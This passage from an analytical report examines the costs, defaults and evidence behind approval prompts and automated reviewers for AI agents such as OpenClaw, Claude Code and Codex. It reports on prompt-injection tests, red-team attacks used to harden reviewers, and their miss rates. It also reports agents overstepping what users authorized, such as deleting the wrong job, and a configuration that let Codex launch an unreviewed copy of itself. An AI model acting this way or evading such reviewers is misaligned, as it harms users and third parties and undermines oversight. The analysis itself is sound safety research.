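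People may review better than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group of participants approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions that prompts showed them and refused about 60%. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests shown in a conventional prompt and refused 45%. Those refusal rates would raise the daily saving to $1.49 and $1.13, respectively.

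Even a perfect reader would save only $2.50, less than the $4.44 the prompts cost. On these numbers, a user who cares only about their own losses would do better to turn the prompts off. If losses were more common, with the $5,000 loss coming every 1,000 days, a perfect reader would save more than the prompts cost, but someone reading at the testers' level still would not.

An automated reviewer that catches 89% of dangerous actions would save the user $2.23 a day. If the same failures also cost other people $5 a day, for instance clients whose records the agent sends to a stranger, the reviewer prevents $6.68 of harm a day in total. If it costs the user $3 a day in fees, delays and wrongly blocked actions, it is worth having for society as a whole, but the user declines it because $3 is more than the $2.23 they would save.

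| Setting | Daily cost to the user | Daily cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts that catch 13.6% | $6.60 | $10.92 |
| Automated reviewer that catches 89% | $3.28 | $3.83 |
| No review | $2.50 | $7.50 |

Each figure adds the cost of the review to the harm it fails to prevent. Having no review gives the lowest total for the user, while the automated reviewer gives the lowest total for everyone together. Anderson reports a similar observation by the economist Hal Varian that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers from attack, but hardly $1 to stop those computers from attacking somebody else.

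The social case for the reviewer depends on how well it works, which the 89% figure may overstate. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested five approval systems that judge an action from text such as the command itself. On SABER, a set of test tasks, harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval and in 14.8% to 18.8% with these systems, so they prevented at most a quarter of it. In one case, the text they were given showed no sign of harm, because the agent ran an innocent-looking script that read a file of secrets and tried to send it out.

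A reviewer that costs $3 a day has to prevent more than 40% of the harm to be worth having. If it prevented a quarter, it would save everyone combined about $1.87 a day. The researchers' system, which also gives the reviewer a report of a command's effects, cut the harm rate by about two-thirds, to 6.7%.

But a better reviewer wouldn't change the user's choice at that price, since even a perfect one saves the user only $2.50. Lowering the price would change it. Anthropic describes the extra computing for its reviewer as small, and in August 2026 it stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for it, so the real cost is probably well below $3 for many users. A developer that absorbs the cost can get users to accept protection that mostly benefits other people, but it needs a reason to absorb it.

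### Why the default matters if anyone can change it

The default matters mainly because many people never work through this sum or even open the settings menu. Let φ be the share of users who never change their settings, and let q be the share of the others who choose the loose setting. Under a strict default, the share of all users on the loose setting is (1 − φ)q. Under a loose default, it is φ + (1 − φ)q. Moving the default from strict to loose therefore raises the share by φ.

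For example, if 60% of users never change the default and half of the rest prefer the loose setting, 20% of users end up on the loose setting under a strict default and 80% under a loose one, even though their preferences are the same in both cases.

The calculation assumes that people who choose a setting would choose the same one under either default. It also assumes that φ stays the same, although frequent prompts may well drive people to the settings menu. If clicking "don't ask again" counts as changing a setting, φ is at most 38% among Claude Code users, since 62% had done that or used the no-approval mode. φ is probably higher among people who use a consumer assistant for their email, in which case defaults would matter most for the people developers hear from least.

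The best-known evidence comes from pensions. In 2001, Madrian and Shea studied a large American company that had begun enrolling employees in its retirement plan automatically, while letting them opt out. Choi, Laibson and colleagues report that participation among new employees rose by 48 percentage points. If everyone who made an active choice would have made the same choice under the old rule, φ was 48% for that decision.

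Most effects are smaller. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default increased its use by 27 percentage points on average. Forty-six of the 58 results were clearly positive, ten were unclear and two went the other way. Defaults had more influence in consumer decisions and in cases where people took the default as a recommendation. Users could easily see a developer's choice of permissions as a recommendation. If so, it may also sway people who do open the menu, which would make the shift larger than φ.

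Researchers still disagree about the size of such effects. They are more likely to publish striking results, which inflates averages. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed a large collection of studies of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented. Correcting for this bias cut the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with plausible values from zero to 0.43.

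Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero average depends on assuming a symmetrical spread of effects, and that it hides real effects. This is reasonable, especially since an average across reminders, labels and defaults reveals little about defaults alone. Jachimowicz and colleagues also looked for missing studies and found that, if anything, the missing ones had larger effects. A weaker default seems likely to move some users, but the pension figure is a poor guide to how many.

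### Reputation and paying customers

One objection is that the market should correct the problem, because careless developers lose customers. Reputation would raise s, because when people blame the developer for damage, some of the harm becomes the developer's loss. Paying customers would raise m, because each is worth more. Those who fear an accident may also leave when the default becomes looser, which would reduce ΔN or make it negative.

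Both corrections require customers to know which agents are dangerous. The economist George Akerlof showed that bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't judge quality, and Anderson applied his argument to security products. In a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, where only the sellers can tell them apart, buyers at first offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and the price falls to $1,000.

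Users can see within an hour how many prompts a personal agent shows them, but H may stay hidden for years. A developer who works hard to reduce H will struggle to charge for it, because a careless rival can make the same promises. The market for agents needn't collapse as Akerlof's does, since people can test software and developers have reputations to protect, but competition will tend to reward the qualities customers can see.

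Independent testing could make H visible. In the prompt-injection tests that Anthropic commissioned, no attack got past Anthropic's automated reviewer, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's Codex with its own reviewer on. Anthropic published the comparison, which suggests it thinks safety attracts customers. But OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time the results appeared, and Anthropic, which sells one of the products tested, chose the tester and paid for the test. Anderson saw the same weakness in Common Criteria, an official scheme for evaluating security products, where vendors paid for the evaluations and so had a reason to look for the most lenient evaluator.

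A developer's reputation also depends on whom people blame. If a user turns on a no-approval mode with a frightening name and then loses files, the developer can point to the warning. That defense is much weaker if the user never changed the settings. Concern for reputation should therefore discourage loose defaults more than loose options, and a developer who wants to please impatient users without taking the blame has a reason to make the looser mode optional rather than the default.

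The effect of paying customers is harder to predict. A higher m multiplies ΔN whether ΔN is positive or negative, so it makes loosening more profitable when customers mainly want speed. The commercial websites with weak password rules were in roughly that position. Business buyers may be more cautious, and Anthropic at first left its automated reviewer off by default for enterprise customers so that administrators could examine the change. But *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three such customers, describes reviewing every command as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours.

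Even customers who fully understood the risks would have little reason to pay for other people's safety. In the daily calculation, a fully informed user values the automated reviewer at $2.23. The remaining $4.45 of harm it prevents would fall on other people, and it affects the developer's decision only if those people can make the developer bear some of the cost.

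## OpenClaw: defaults tightened and loosened in 2026

Because OpenClaw is free software, its developers have little to gain from each user or to lose from any damage it causes. They work in public, so outsiders can trace the defaults from one release to the next. In March 2026 the developers removed some of the tools new users got by default, then restored most of them the same month. In April they changed the default so that OpenClaw runs commands without asking for approval. Later they tightened several of the remaining rules.

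### One trusted operator

Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) wrote on January 30 that the project was two months old and had over 114,000 stars on GitHub. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use. Willison found the adoption even more striking given how hard OpenClaw was to set up. That difficulty suggests that the early users were more technical than most.

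Many users also write code for the project. According to *OpenAI cuts off Cursor*, nearly 1,000 people contributed to OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, more than 500 of them for the first time. Users who contribute can therefore shape the defaults directly to suit their own tastes.

OpenClaw runs as a background program called the gateway, which receives messages, calls the language model and applies the permission rules. The owner can pair other devices, called nodes, with the gateway, and the agent can then run commands on them too.

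Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, each gateway is meant to protect one "trust boundary", meaning a single owner or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who may message the agent shares its powers, so a friend who can message an agent with shell access can in effect run commands on the owner's computer. The developers therefore decide first who may talk to the agent, then limit where it can act. They rely on the model last because they assume someone will manage to manipulate it.

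This approach handles people better than it handles content, such as a stranger's email. The developers advise strict tool rules and sandboxing for anyone who connects such content to the agent, but they close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack bypasses a policy, a login or a sandbox. Under that rule, fewer attacks count as vulnerabilities when the defaults are looser. For example, an email that tricks the agent into running a harmful command doesn't count if the agent was already allowed to run any command without asking.

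The table lists the main changes to the defaults. The first two parts of a version number give the year and month of release, and the third is only a counter.

| Release | Layer | Change to the default | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026.3.2 (March 3) | Tools | New local installs get messaging tools only | Stricter |
| 2026.3.7 (March) | Tools | New local installs get files and commands again | Looser |
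| 2026.3.31 | Tools | Installation of risky plugins fails | Stricter |
| 2026.4.2 (April) | Approval | Commands on the owner's machines run without a prompt | Looser |
| By June | Approval | A prompt that nobody can answer counts as a refusal | Stricter |
| 2026.8.1 (August) | Approval | "Always allow" covers one exact command in one folder | Stricter |
| 2026.8.1 (August) | Accounts and credentials | The owner's other machines can join after an automatic key check | Fewer prompts |
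| 2026.9.2 (September) | Tools | Agents on one gateway can read each other's conversations | Looser |

### The agent that could only talk

Before March, OpenClaw's setup program did not choose a tool profile, and new users started with broad access to files and commands. The code change *feat(onboarding)!: default tools profile to messaging* made setup select the messaging profile unless the user had already chosen another. The developers wanted users to have the broader tools only if they opted in. Eight days before the release, Willison (2026) shared a user's account of an OpenClaw agent that deleted an inbox after being told to confirm first, but the developers did not cite that account when they announced the change.

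OpenClaw's developers announced the new profile prominently, marking it "breaking" in the notes for 2026.3.2, the usual label for a change that may stop something people rely on from working. The profile applied only to new local installs, so complaints would come from new users and from people who ran the setup again.

CoClaw, a community site that tracked the reports, describes two of them. In issue 34810, a user's agent suddenly lost the tools to run commands and to read and write files. It could still send messages and manage conversations, and the user said it had become a chat-only assistant. In issue 36968, a user asked the agent to read a file in its own working folder and found that the reading tool was unavailable.

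Users could fix this by changing one setting from "messaging" to "coding", but they reported a fault, apparently without realizing that a default had changed. Most people can't switch away from a default they don't know about, even when the switch is easy. The reports are therefore better evidence of what users expected than of how they would have weighed the risk if the setup program had explained it.

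The developers changed the default to the coding profile in version 2026.3.7. They listed the change, *fix: default local onboarding tools profile to coding*, under bug fixes and described it as "restoring file/runtime tools". They also thanked an outside contributor and cited two pull requests (proposed code changes). One is number 34958, only 148 after the first complaint. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, so somebody seems to have proposed a related change soon after that complaint appeared.

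The entry doesn't cite either issue, and two reports can't show how many people were affected. Still, the change gave new users exactly the tools the two reporters were missing, and the developers called it a repair. Nothing else in OpenClaw's history supports the causal claim better.

It supports a narrow version of the claim, though. The reporters wanted wide access, or at least enough for the agent to do what they had installed it to do. In CoClaw's account, they did not ask for fewer prompts or for an agent without limits. The developers said the coding profile would keep file and command tools "without forcing the unrestricted `full` profile". New users may therefore have ended up with somewhat fewer tools than people who had installed OpenClaw in February.

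A broken first-run experience explains these events almost as well as user demand does. Someone who installs an agent to work on files and finds that it can't open one will assume the software is faulty, whatever they think about permissions. The two explanations would call for different remedies. If the problem was that nobody had told new users about the limit, the setup program could have asked them what they wanted. The OpenClaw branch *Onboard: add tools profile selection* did that, offering four profiles (minimal, messaging, coding and full) and defaulting to messaging when the user did not choose.

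The fix in 2026.3.7 changed the default without asking new users to choose. This was simpler and spared them a decision they might not have understood. But it also gave file and command tools to people who only wanted to chat with an assistant on WhatsApp. They had no reason to complain about the messaging profile and would not have filed an issue under either default.

### Commands without approval

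At the end of March, the developers tightened another part of the tools layer. From version 2026.3.31, risky plugin installs "fail closed", meaning installation stops when the software's checks flag a problem. Plugins give an agent new abilities, so this default limits what an owner can add by accident.

The next change loosened the defaults. In the notes for 2026.4.2, OpenClaw's developers wrote that commands on the gateway and on paired devices would now "default to YOLO mode". One setting removed the requirement that commands be on an approved list, and another turned off the prompt that would otherwise have appeared.

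The best evidence of the earlier default is a design document in which OpenClaw's developers listed the goal "Keep defaults safe" and chose "on-miss" as the default for prompts. Under that rule, a command on the owner's approved list runs at once and any other command needs approval. Suppose the owner asks the agent to tidy a downloads folder, and the agent decides to delete forty files with a command that isn't on the list. With "on-miss", the owner sees a prompt before anything is deleted, whereas under the April default the agent deletes the files before the owner hears about it. The design document is an undated plan and doesn't prove how every release before April behaved, but the wording of the April entry also implies that the default had been stricter.

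The March and April changes matter more together than separately. Approval prompts would hardly matter with the messaging profile, because the agent would have no tool for running commands. The old approval rule would at least have shown the owner unfamiliar commands if the agent had the coding profile. A new local install in April had the coding profile and no approval prompts. By default, it also ran tools from the owner's main conversation directly on the host computer, without a sandbox, according to OpenClaw's README.

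The April change probably also reached more people. The setup program wrote the March profile for new installs. The April entry describes a default of the running program, which would apply to anyone who updated and had never chosen a setting.

Yet the developers gave the looser default less prominence. They listed it among ordinary changes, while the "breaking" section of the same notes covered two settings that had moved within the configuration file. This follows the normal convention of labeling a change "breaking" only if it might stop an existing setup from working, which removing a prompt doesn't do. But an owner who read only that section would have learned where the web-search settings had gone, not that the agent no longer asked before running commands.

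The developers gave no reason in the entry. It also has no pull-request number, which might have led to a discussion, so the public record of the change is a single sentence. The missing number isn't suspicious in itself, since four of the fifteen entries in that list lack one.

### An automated reviewer, for those who turn it on

In May, OpenClaw's developers added "auto" mode, a middle option between approval prompts and no approval, in which a model reviews unfamiliar commands. *Safer Than YOLO*, the post introducing it, said the mode was modeled on the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. The post described no-approval mode as useful for trusted automation but too blunt to be the only good choice for everyday use.

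Auto mode first checks a command against the owner's approved list and some fixed safety rules, and runs it if it matches. Otherwise, the software gives the reviewer the command, its arguments, the folder it would run in, the names of the environment variables and an analysis of the command's structure. In the May version, the reviewer could approve a single run of a command it judged low-risk. Riskier or unclear commands went to the owner, as did any that contained instructions to the reviewer. The owner could choose a stronger model for reviewing than for the agent's ordinary work.

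New users would not get this protection automatically. "We are not changing the default today," the developers wrote. They said they were testing auto mode in public and would consider making it the default for more users if it proved useful. They also stated the principle that OpenClaw should protect people without taking away the operator's choice.

The principle is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which mode should be the default, because an owner could still choose no approval if auto became the default.

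One practical obstacle may be that many owners leave their agents to run scheduled jobs overnight. In auto mode, a doubtful command has to wait for a person, and if nobody is available the software may refuse it. A job that had worked for weeks would then fail, and the developers might face the March complaints again from a larger group. This is a guess, because the developers did not give it as their reason.

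In late November, OpenClaw's documentation still listed full access with no ordinary prompts as the default for commands on the gateway and paired devices. Yet OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommended auto mode for coding agents that need access to the host, and suggested the no-approval mode for a trusted machine that should skip prompts. Owners running coding agents, a common use, therefore had to select the recommended mode themselves.

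The reviewer could now approve medium-risk commands, which further reduced interruptions. It could also refuse a command outright and tell the agent why, so that the agent could look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row on the gateway, the software called in a person.

### Why the April prompts went

The strongest argument that user demand led to the April change relies on evidence about users in general. Many people who run coding agents turn off approval prompts, and OpenClaw's developers later wrote about letting safe commands run "without nagging you". Some OpenClaw users had probably complained, but the developers cited no complaint when they changed the default. The March fix, by contrast, matched public reports of a specific problem. No comparable reports are known for the April change.

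Reducing support load is a plausible alternative explanation for turning approval prompts off. After release 2026.3.31, some users' commands failed because the software wrongly required device pairing. Six of the fixes in 2026.4.2 concern the approval system, including one that restored a missing "Allow Always" button in Telegram and another that got follow-up messages delivered after an approval. An agent looks as broken when a prompt never arrives as when a tool is missing. Turning prompts off would have spared the developers many reports of such problems.

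However, the developers also did a lot of work on prompts in the same release. Besides making the repairs, they turned on approvals by chat message automatically wherever the software could identify the owner. Developers who only wanted to get rid of the approval system would be unlikely to do this. They seem to have wanted prompts to work well for owners who chose them, which fits a deliberate decision to make prompts optional but doesn't explain why they made it.

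The developers' own preference is the explanation that best fits what they wrote. Their documentation calls the no-prompt default intentional and links it to having a single trusted operator. The argument is that if only the owner gives orders, asking the owner to confirm them adds little. This is less convincing when the model misunderstands an order or takes instructions from an email.

The trust model also doesn't explain why the developers adopted the looser default in April rather than in February. OpenClaw's setup guide already described it as a personal agent with "one trusted operator boundary" in March, when the tool default was at its strictest and the prompts were still in place. The trust model is compatible with either default, though it can explain why the developers felt comfortable with the looser one.

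Another possibility is that the developers were relying on protection outside OpenClaw. In the May post they described the no-approval mode as useful "only when the surrounding environment is already trusted", for instance on a machine isolated from everything important. That is a good reason to offer the mode but a poor one for making it the default, because a person who installs OpenClaw on an everyday laptop and changes nothing has no such isolation.

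The available evidence doesn't favor any of these explanations strongly enough to name it as the cause. The April change is compatible with the user-demand explanation but shouldn't count as independent confirmation of it.

### Strict with strangers, easy on the owner

The developers kept commands on the host free of prompts but tightened other rules. In May, OpenClaw's documentation still described a no-approval default under which an action could go ahead if it needed a prompt and nobody could answer. By June, it listed refusal as the fallback unless the owner chose otherwise. The change makes little difference to owners who never see prompts and mostly protects those who had turned prompts on but were away when one appeared.

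At the end of June, the developers linked some tightening to user feedback. OpenClaw (2026) began its notes for version 2026.6.11 with "We heard the feedback" and promised "safer admin defaults" along with fixes for misplaced replies and failed connections. The feedback seems to have been mainly about reliability, so this is weak evidence that users had asked for safety. But the developers did present stricter defaults as part of a more dependable product.

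OpenClaw's August rebuild, *v2026.8.1*, gave each conversation a permission mode, ranging from read-only through "guarded" and "workspace" to full access, which was reserved for administrators. The owner of a personal installation is its administrator, so this restriction mainly affects other members of a team. Conversations without a mode kept the old behavior, which avoided another round of complaints but left earlier loose settings in place.

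In August, the developers also tightened "Always allow", which now covers one exact command, with the same arguments and in the same folder. Approvals saved under the older rule stopped working after the upgrade, so owners had to grant them again. This added interruptions, so reducing them was not the developers' only aim. The change inconvenienced owners who had kept prompts on, since those on the default settings had no saved approvals to lose.

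Smaller changes in the same release both loosened and tightened defaults. One fix made full-access conversations run without OpenClaw's own approval prompts, while another required a person's approval for shell commands whose effects the software couldn't determine. A further change let the owner's other machines join the gateway without manual approval, replacing the prompt with an automated check, as an automated reviewer does for commands. The software logs in to the new machine over SSH, a standard method of secure remote access, and accepts it only if its key matches exactly. Owners who want to approve each machine themselves have to turn this off.

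The pairing rule, which makes unknown senders wait for the owner's approval, remained the default throughout the year. When the coding profile became the default in March, the setup program still created a password-like token for the gateway, even if only the owner's computer could reach the gateway. The program also restricted Telegram and WhatsApp messages to approved numbers and left remote access through the networking service Tailscale turned off. By late 2026, OpenClaw's *Policy as code* described approvals that lapse if the command or its files change before the command runs.

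These strict defaults take little of the owner's time. A new contact needs approval only once, while a busy agent might request approval for commands all day. Users who want few interruptions have much less reason to object to the pairing rule than to command prompts, and a developer who listened to them would choose roughly the defaults OpenClaw has. But a developer who assumed one trusted operator would choose much the same defaults without listening to users at all.

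A change in September better distinguishes the two explanations. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2*, agents on the same gateway can now read and search one another's conversations, which may include other users' transcripts, unless the owner has restricted this. The developers put a warning at the top of the notes and told people who share a gateway to review their settings before upgrading. Sandboxed conversations still have more limited read access.

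The September change removed no prompts, so a wish for fewer interruptions can't explain it. Some owners may have wanted wider access, so that their agents could find information in each other's conversations. The trust model is a more direct explanation, because if everyone on a gateway trusts everyone else, the developers see little need to restrict access between agents. But while the owner who risks losing a file has accepted that risk, a teammate may not have agreed to have their conversation made searchable.

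Later releases continued to add restrictions but did not bring back default approval prompts for commands. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) lists two releases on November 10. One, for people who stay on an older, more stable version, stopped the agent from automatically attaching photos and screenshots from paired devices to its replies. The other, 2026.11.3, restricted image previews from a required sandbox to permitted folders, even in full-access mode. It added no configuration options, and the documentation still listed the no-approval default for commands later that month.

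## Coding agents: from asking each time to automated review

OpenClaw's developers first stopped asking users to approve commands, then later added an automated reviewer as an option. Anthropic kept approval prompts as the default in Claude Code until it had an automated reviewer to replace them, and made the reviewer the default in August 2026. Users see far fewer prompts either way, but in Claude Code a model still checks most risky actions. The value of that check depends on how often the reviewer is right and how carefully people were reading the prompts it replaced.

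### Six months from preview to default

Before the change, new users started in what Anthropic now calls Manual mode. Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval for every file edit and shell command. In its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 24, 2026), Anthropic called this a safe default but acknowledged that users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Those who wanted to could skip approvals with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag, which Anthropic advised against using outside isolated environments.

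Auto mode was meant as a compromise. It began as a preview on the Team plan, where users had to turn it on. It reached Max subscribers on April 16 (Anthropic, *Changelog*, 2026) and was later extended to the Pro plan (Anthropic, *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, 2026). In June, Anthropic (2026) offered it to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It was still optional when it became generally available on July 10.

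On August 7, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. People who had already chosen a default kept it, though some were asked once whether to switch. Enterprise and API customers stayed in Manual mode at first.

That exception lasted about six weeks. The new default reached every plan and provider on September 25 and 28, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026). An Enterprise or API user who opens Claude Code in a terminal or in the VS Code editor now starts in auto mode unless that user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. According to Anthropic's documentation, exceptions include organizations that use its settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, which start in Manual mode. Scripts that run Claude Code unattended also start in Manual mode, and an action that needs approval fails unless the script's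 author has arranged for it. Anthropic had started some of these unattended runs in auto mode in late September but reversed that on October 16.

On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed for their organizations. Anthropic noted that its published safety data covered only Claude Code, which makes this step harder to justify than the August one. Programmers can usually recover an overwritten file because they keep their projects under version control, but an email can't be taken back once it has reached the wrong person.

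### How a request gets through

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a failing test and publish the fix. In auto mode, the software first applies fixed rules, including the user's own lists of commands to allow, block or ask about. Claude may also read files and edit all but a few protected files in the project folder without review.

The remaining actions, such as running the tests or installing a package, go to the automated reviewer. In the design that Anthropic published in March, the reviewer starts with a quick yes-or-no check and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the action passes, it runs. Otherwise, the reviewer reasons about it at more length before making the final decision. The reviewer can read the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations of them, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

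The automated review normally allows Claude to publish the fix to the project's own repository, but blocks a "force push", which overwrites the repository's history, unless the user specifically asked for one. After a refusal, Claude usually tries something safer, such as publishing to a new branch. The user sees a notification and can approve the blocked action.

Approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In auto mode, Claude Code still prompts the user about anything they have listed under "ask" and about the first attempt to read a file outside the working folders. If the reviewer returns no verdict, the action does not run.

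For this task, a user with no rules of their own may see no prompts in auto mode, but would have seen at least four in Manual mode, for the edit, the test run, the installation and the publication.

For some users, though, auto mode means more review. If they had told Claude Code to run any Python command without asking, auto mode suspends that rule, because the rule would let the most powerful commands skip the reviewer.

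### The March results

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions before the launch. The table gives its error rates with the quick check alone and with both checks.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

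The 10,000 actions came from Anthropic employees' ordinary use of Claude Code, so they are a good measure of how often the reviewer interferes with work at Anthropic. It is less certain how often it would interfere at companies whose systems it has no information about.

An action overreaches if the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The 52 cases are the most relevant of the three sets because they were real, but there are few of them. A miss rate of 17% is about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

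The invented leaks are numerous enough to give a steady figure, but they measure how the reviewer handles leaks as Anthropic imagined them.

Anthropic could have let the quick check decide on its own. That would have missed fewer dangerous actions, but it would have caused about 850 needless blocks in 10,000 actions instead of 40. Anthropic added the slower check to reduce those blocks and accepted more misses as a result. So the wish for fewer interruptions influenced how strict the reviewer is, as well as the decision to have one. The trade may still be sensible, since a reviewer that kept blocking harmless work would drive people back to the no-approval mode.

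Anthropic acknowledged that the 17%, though a large improvement for people who had been skipping permissions altogether, was "arguably a regression" for people who approved each action with care. It wrote that auto mode was for the first group and was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside stress test, built from 128 scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions that the graders labeled dangerous.

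### The August results

By August, Anthropic had also compared flagged customer sessions. Serious unrequested harm, meaning damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. There was a gap at every level of severity.

Unlike the March tests, this data comes from real people doing real work. But the percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions, and Anthropic gives no counts. Suppose each mode had led to 63 harmful sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% despite the equal number of harmful sessions. Long unattended sessions might well attract more flags. Or they might contain more harm because more happens in them, in which case the comparison is unfair to auto mode. The sample also covers only accounts that had agreed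 to share their data. The data makes it unlikely that auto mode is much worse than manual approval as people practice it, but doesn't show how much better auto mode is.

The outside firm Trajectory Labs tested Anthropic's models against prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. The reviewer had almost nothing to stop, however, because the models already ignored nearly all of the planted instructions. In the no-approval mode, only 0.09% of attempts against the same models succeeded, or about two attempts if each of the three models faced all 720.

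The same test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer. When Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol had full access, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded, or about 137 of 720. With automated review on, 5.83% succeeded, or about 42. Part of that improvement may come from the sandbox, since full access removes both the sandbox and the review.

A third exercise tested Anthropic's reviewer more directly. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones, which Anthropic used to strengthen the reviewer. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks in the second round, so the improvement was not due only to the reviewer memorizing known attacks. The attacks were deliberately more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% figure is a poor guide to the miss rate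 in ordinary use.

### A new standard of comparison

In March, Anthropic mostly compared auto mode with having no review, but in August it asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. By then it had results from its own study, in which paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The two positions are consistent, because a reviewer can be better than the average user and worse than a careful one. Anthropic also never withdrew the March warning, and in the August announcement it still told users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

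At launch, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. In September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed the isolation that auto mode needs as "None", with a sandbox as an extra layer of defense. Anthropic probably changed this advice both because it had strengthened the reviewer in the meantime and because few people would accept a default that required them to set up a separate machine first.

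The more awkward problem is that the new default automatically switches people who never chose a mode, and so were still getting prompts, although auto mode was built for people who skip permissions. Someone who types the bypass flag at the start of every session still bypasses permissions, and someone who has saved that preference keeps it unless they accept the offer to switch. Some of the people switched automatically were reading the prompts, and Anthropic's own assessment in March was that auto mode might be a step back for them. Everyone switched this way gets a notice and can return to Manual mode with one keystroke.

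### Codex and the other coding agents

When OpenAI released Codex's command-line tool in April 2025, the tool asked before every edit and command by default. By September 2025, *Introducing upgrades to Codex* described three levels of access: read-only, "auto" and full access. In auto, Codex edits files and runs commands freely inside the project folder but asks before editing files outside it or using the network. In its manual, OpenAI recommends auto for folders under version control and read-only for the rest, so the recommended starting level depends on whether the user could undo a mistake.

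OpenAI added its automated reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026, for reasons much like Anthropic's. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) says that approval prompts frustrate people into choosing full access, writing overly broad rules or approving commands they don't understand. It also describes one configuration file, found among OpenAI's own staff, that permanently allowed Codex to launch a second copy of itself in no-approval mode.

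OpenAI reported that 9,280 of a typical 10,000 actions within the company stayed inside the sandbox. Without auto-review, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven, so a person had to step in only three times. On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of the main kinds of prompt injection. OpenAI wrote those tests, so the figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's.

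OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That description fits Codex better than it would fit Claude Code, because Codex's sandbox stays unchanged and the reviewer decides only whether to allow requests to go outside it. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but auto mode doesn't require it, so a dangerous command that the reviewer wrongly approves can usually reach anything the user can. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a set-up that combines Auto-review with a restricted network and the sandbox that the company requires its own staff to use.

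As of May 2026, Codex still sent requests to the user by default. OpenAI then made the alternative, Auto-review, easier to choose. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, reports a new flag, `--approve-for-me`, that turns it on without any editing of configuration files. The flag arrived on August 7, the day Anthropic announced its new default, though the timing may be a coincidence. OpenAI removed two older settings the same month, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*. One was `--full-auto`, which kept the sandbox despite its name. The other was `untrusted`, which asked before running any command not known to be safe. OpenAI also made the sandbox stricter that month, so that it refuses access to a file when it can't work out which rule applies.

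By the end of 2025, three competitors also let users skip approval: Cursor, an AI code editor; Google's Gemini CLI, which runs in a terminal; and GitHub Copilot, in its agent mode for VS Code. The table gives these three products' positions in 2025 and more recent positions for the other two.

| Agent | Default approval setting | No-approval option | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Automated reviewer | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | Auto mode in March 2026; default on Pro, Max and Team in August, on all plans in September |
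| Codex | Free inside the sandbox; the user approves the rest (May 2026) | `--yolo` | Three levels by September 2025; Auto-review in April 2026 |
| Cursor | On Macs, unlisted commands run in a sandbox (October 2025) | "Run Everything", earlier "YOLO mode" | Sandbox by default on Macs in October 2025 |
| Gemini CLI | Prompts before edits and shell commands (2025) | `--yolo` | Released June 2025 |
| GitHub Copilot | Prompts before terminal commands (2025) | `chat.tools.autoApprove` | Agent mode for all VS Code users in April 2025 |

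None of the five made its no-approval option the default in the period the table covers. Where developers loosened the approval default, they relied on a sandbox (Codex and Cursor) or a reviewer (Claude Code) to provide some of the protection. OpenClaw's April change had neither, which makes it an outlier among these products.

### The business case

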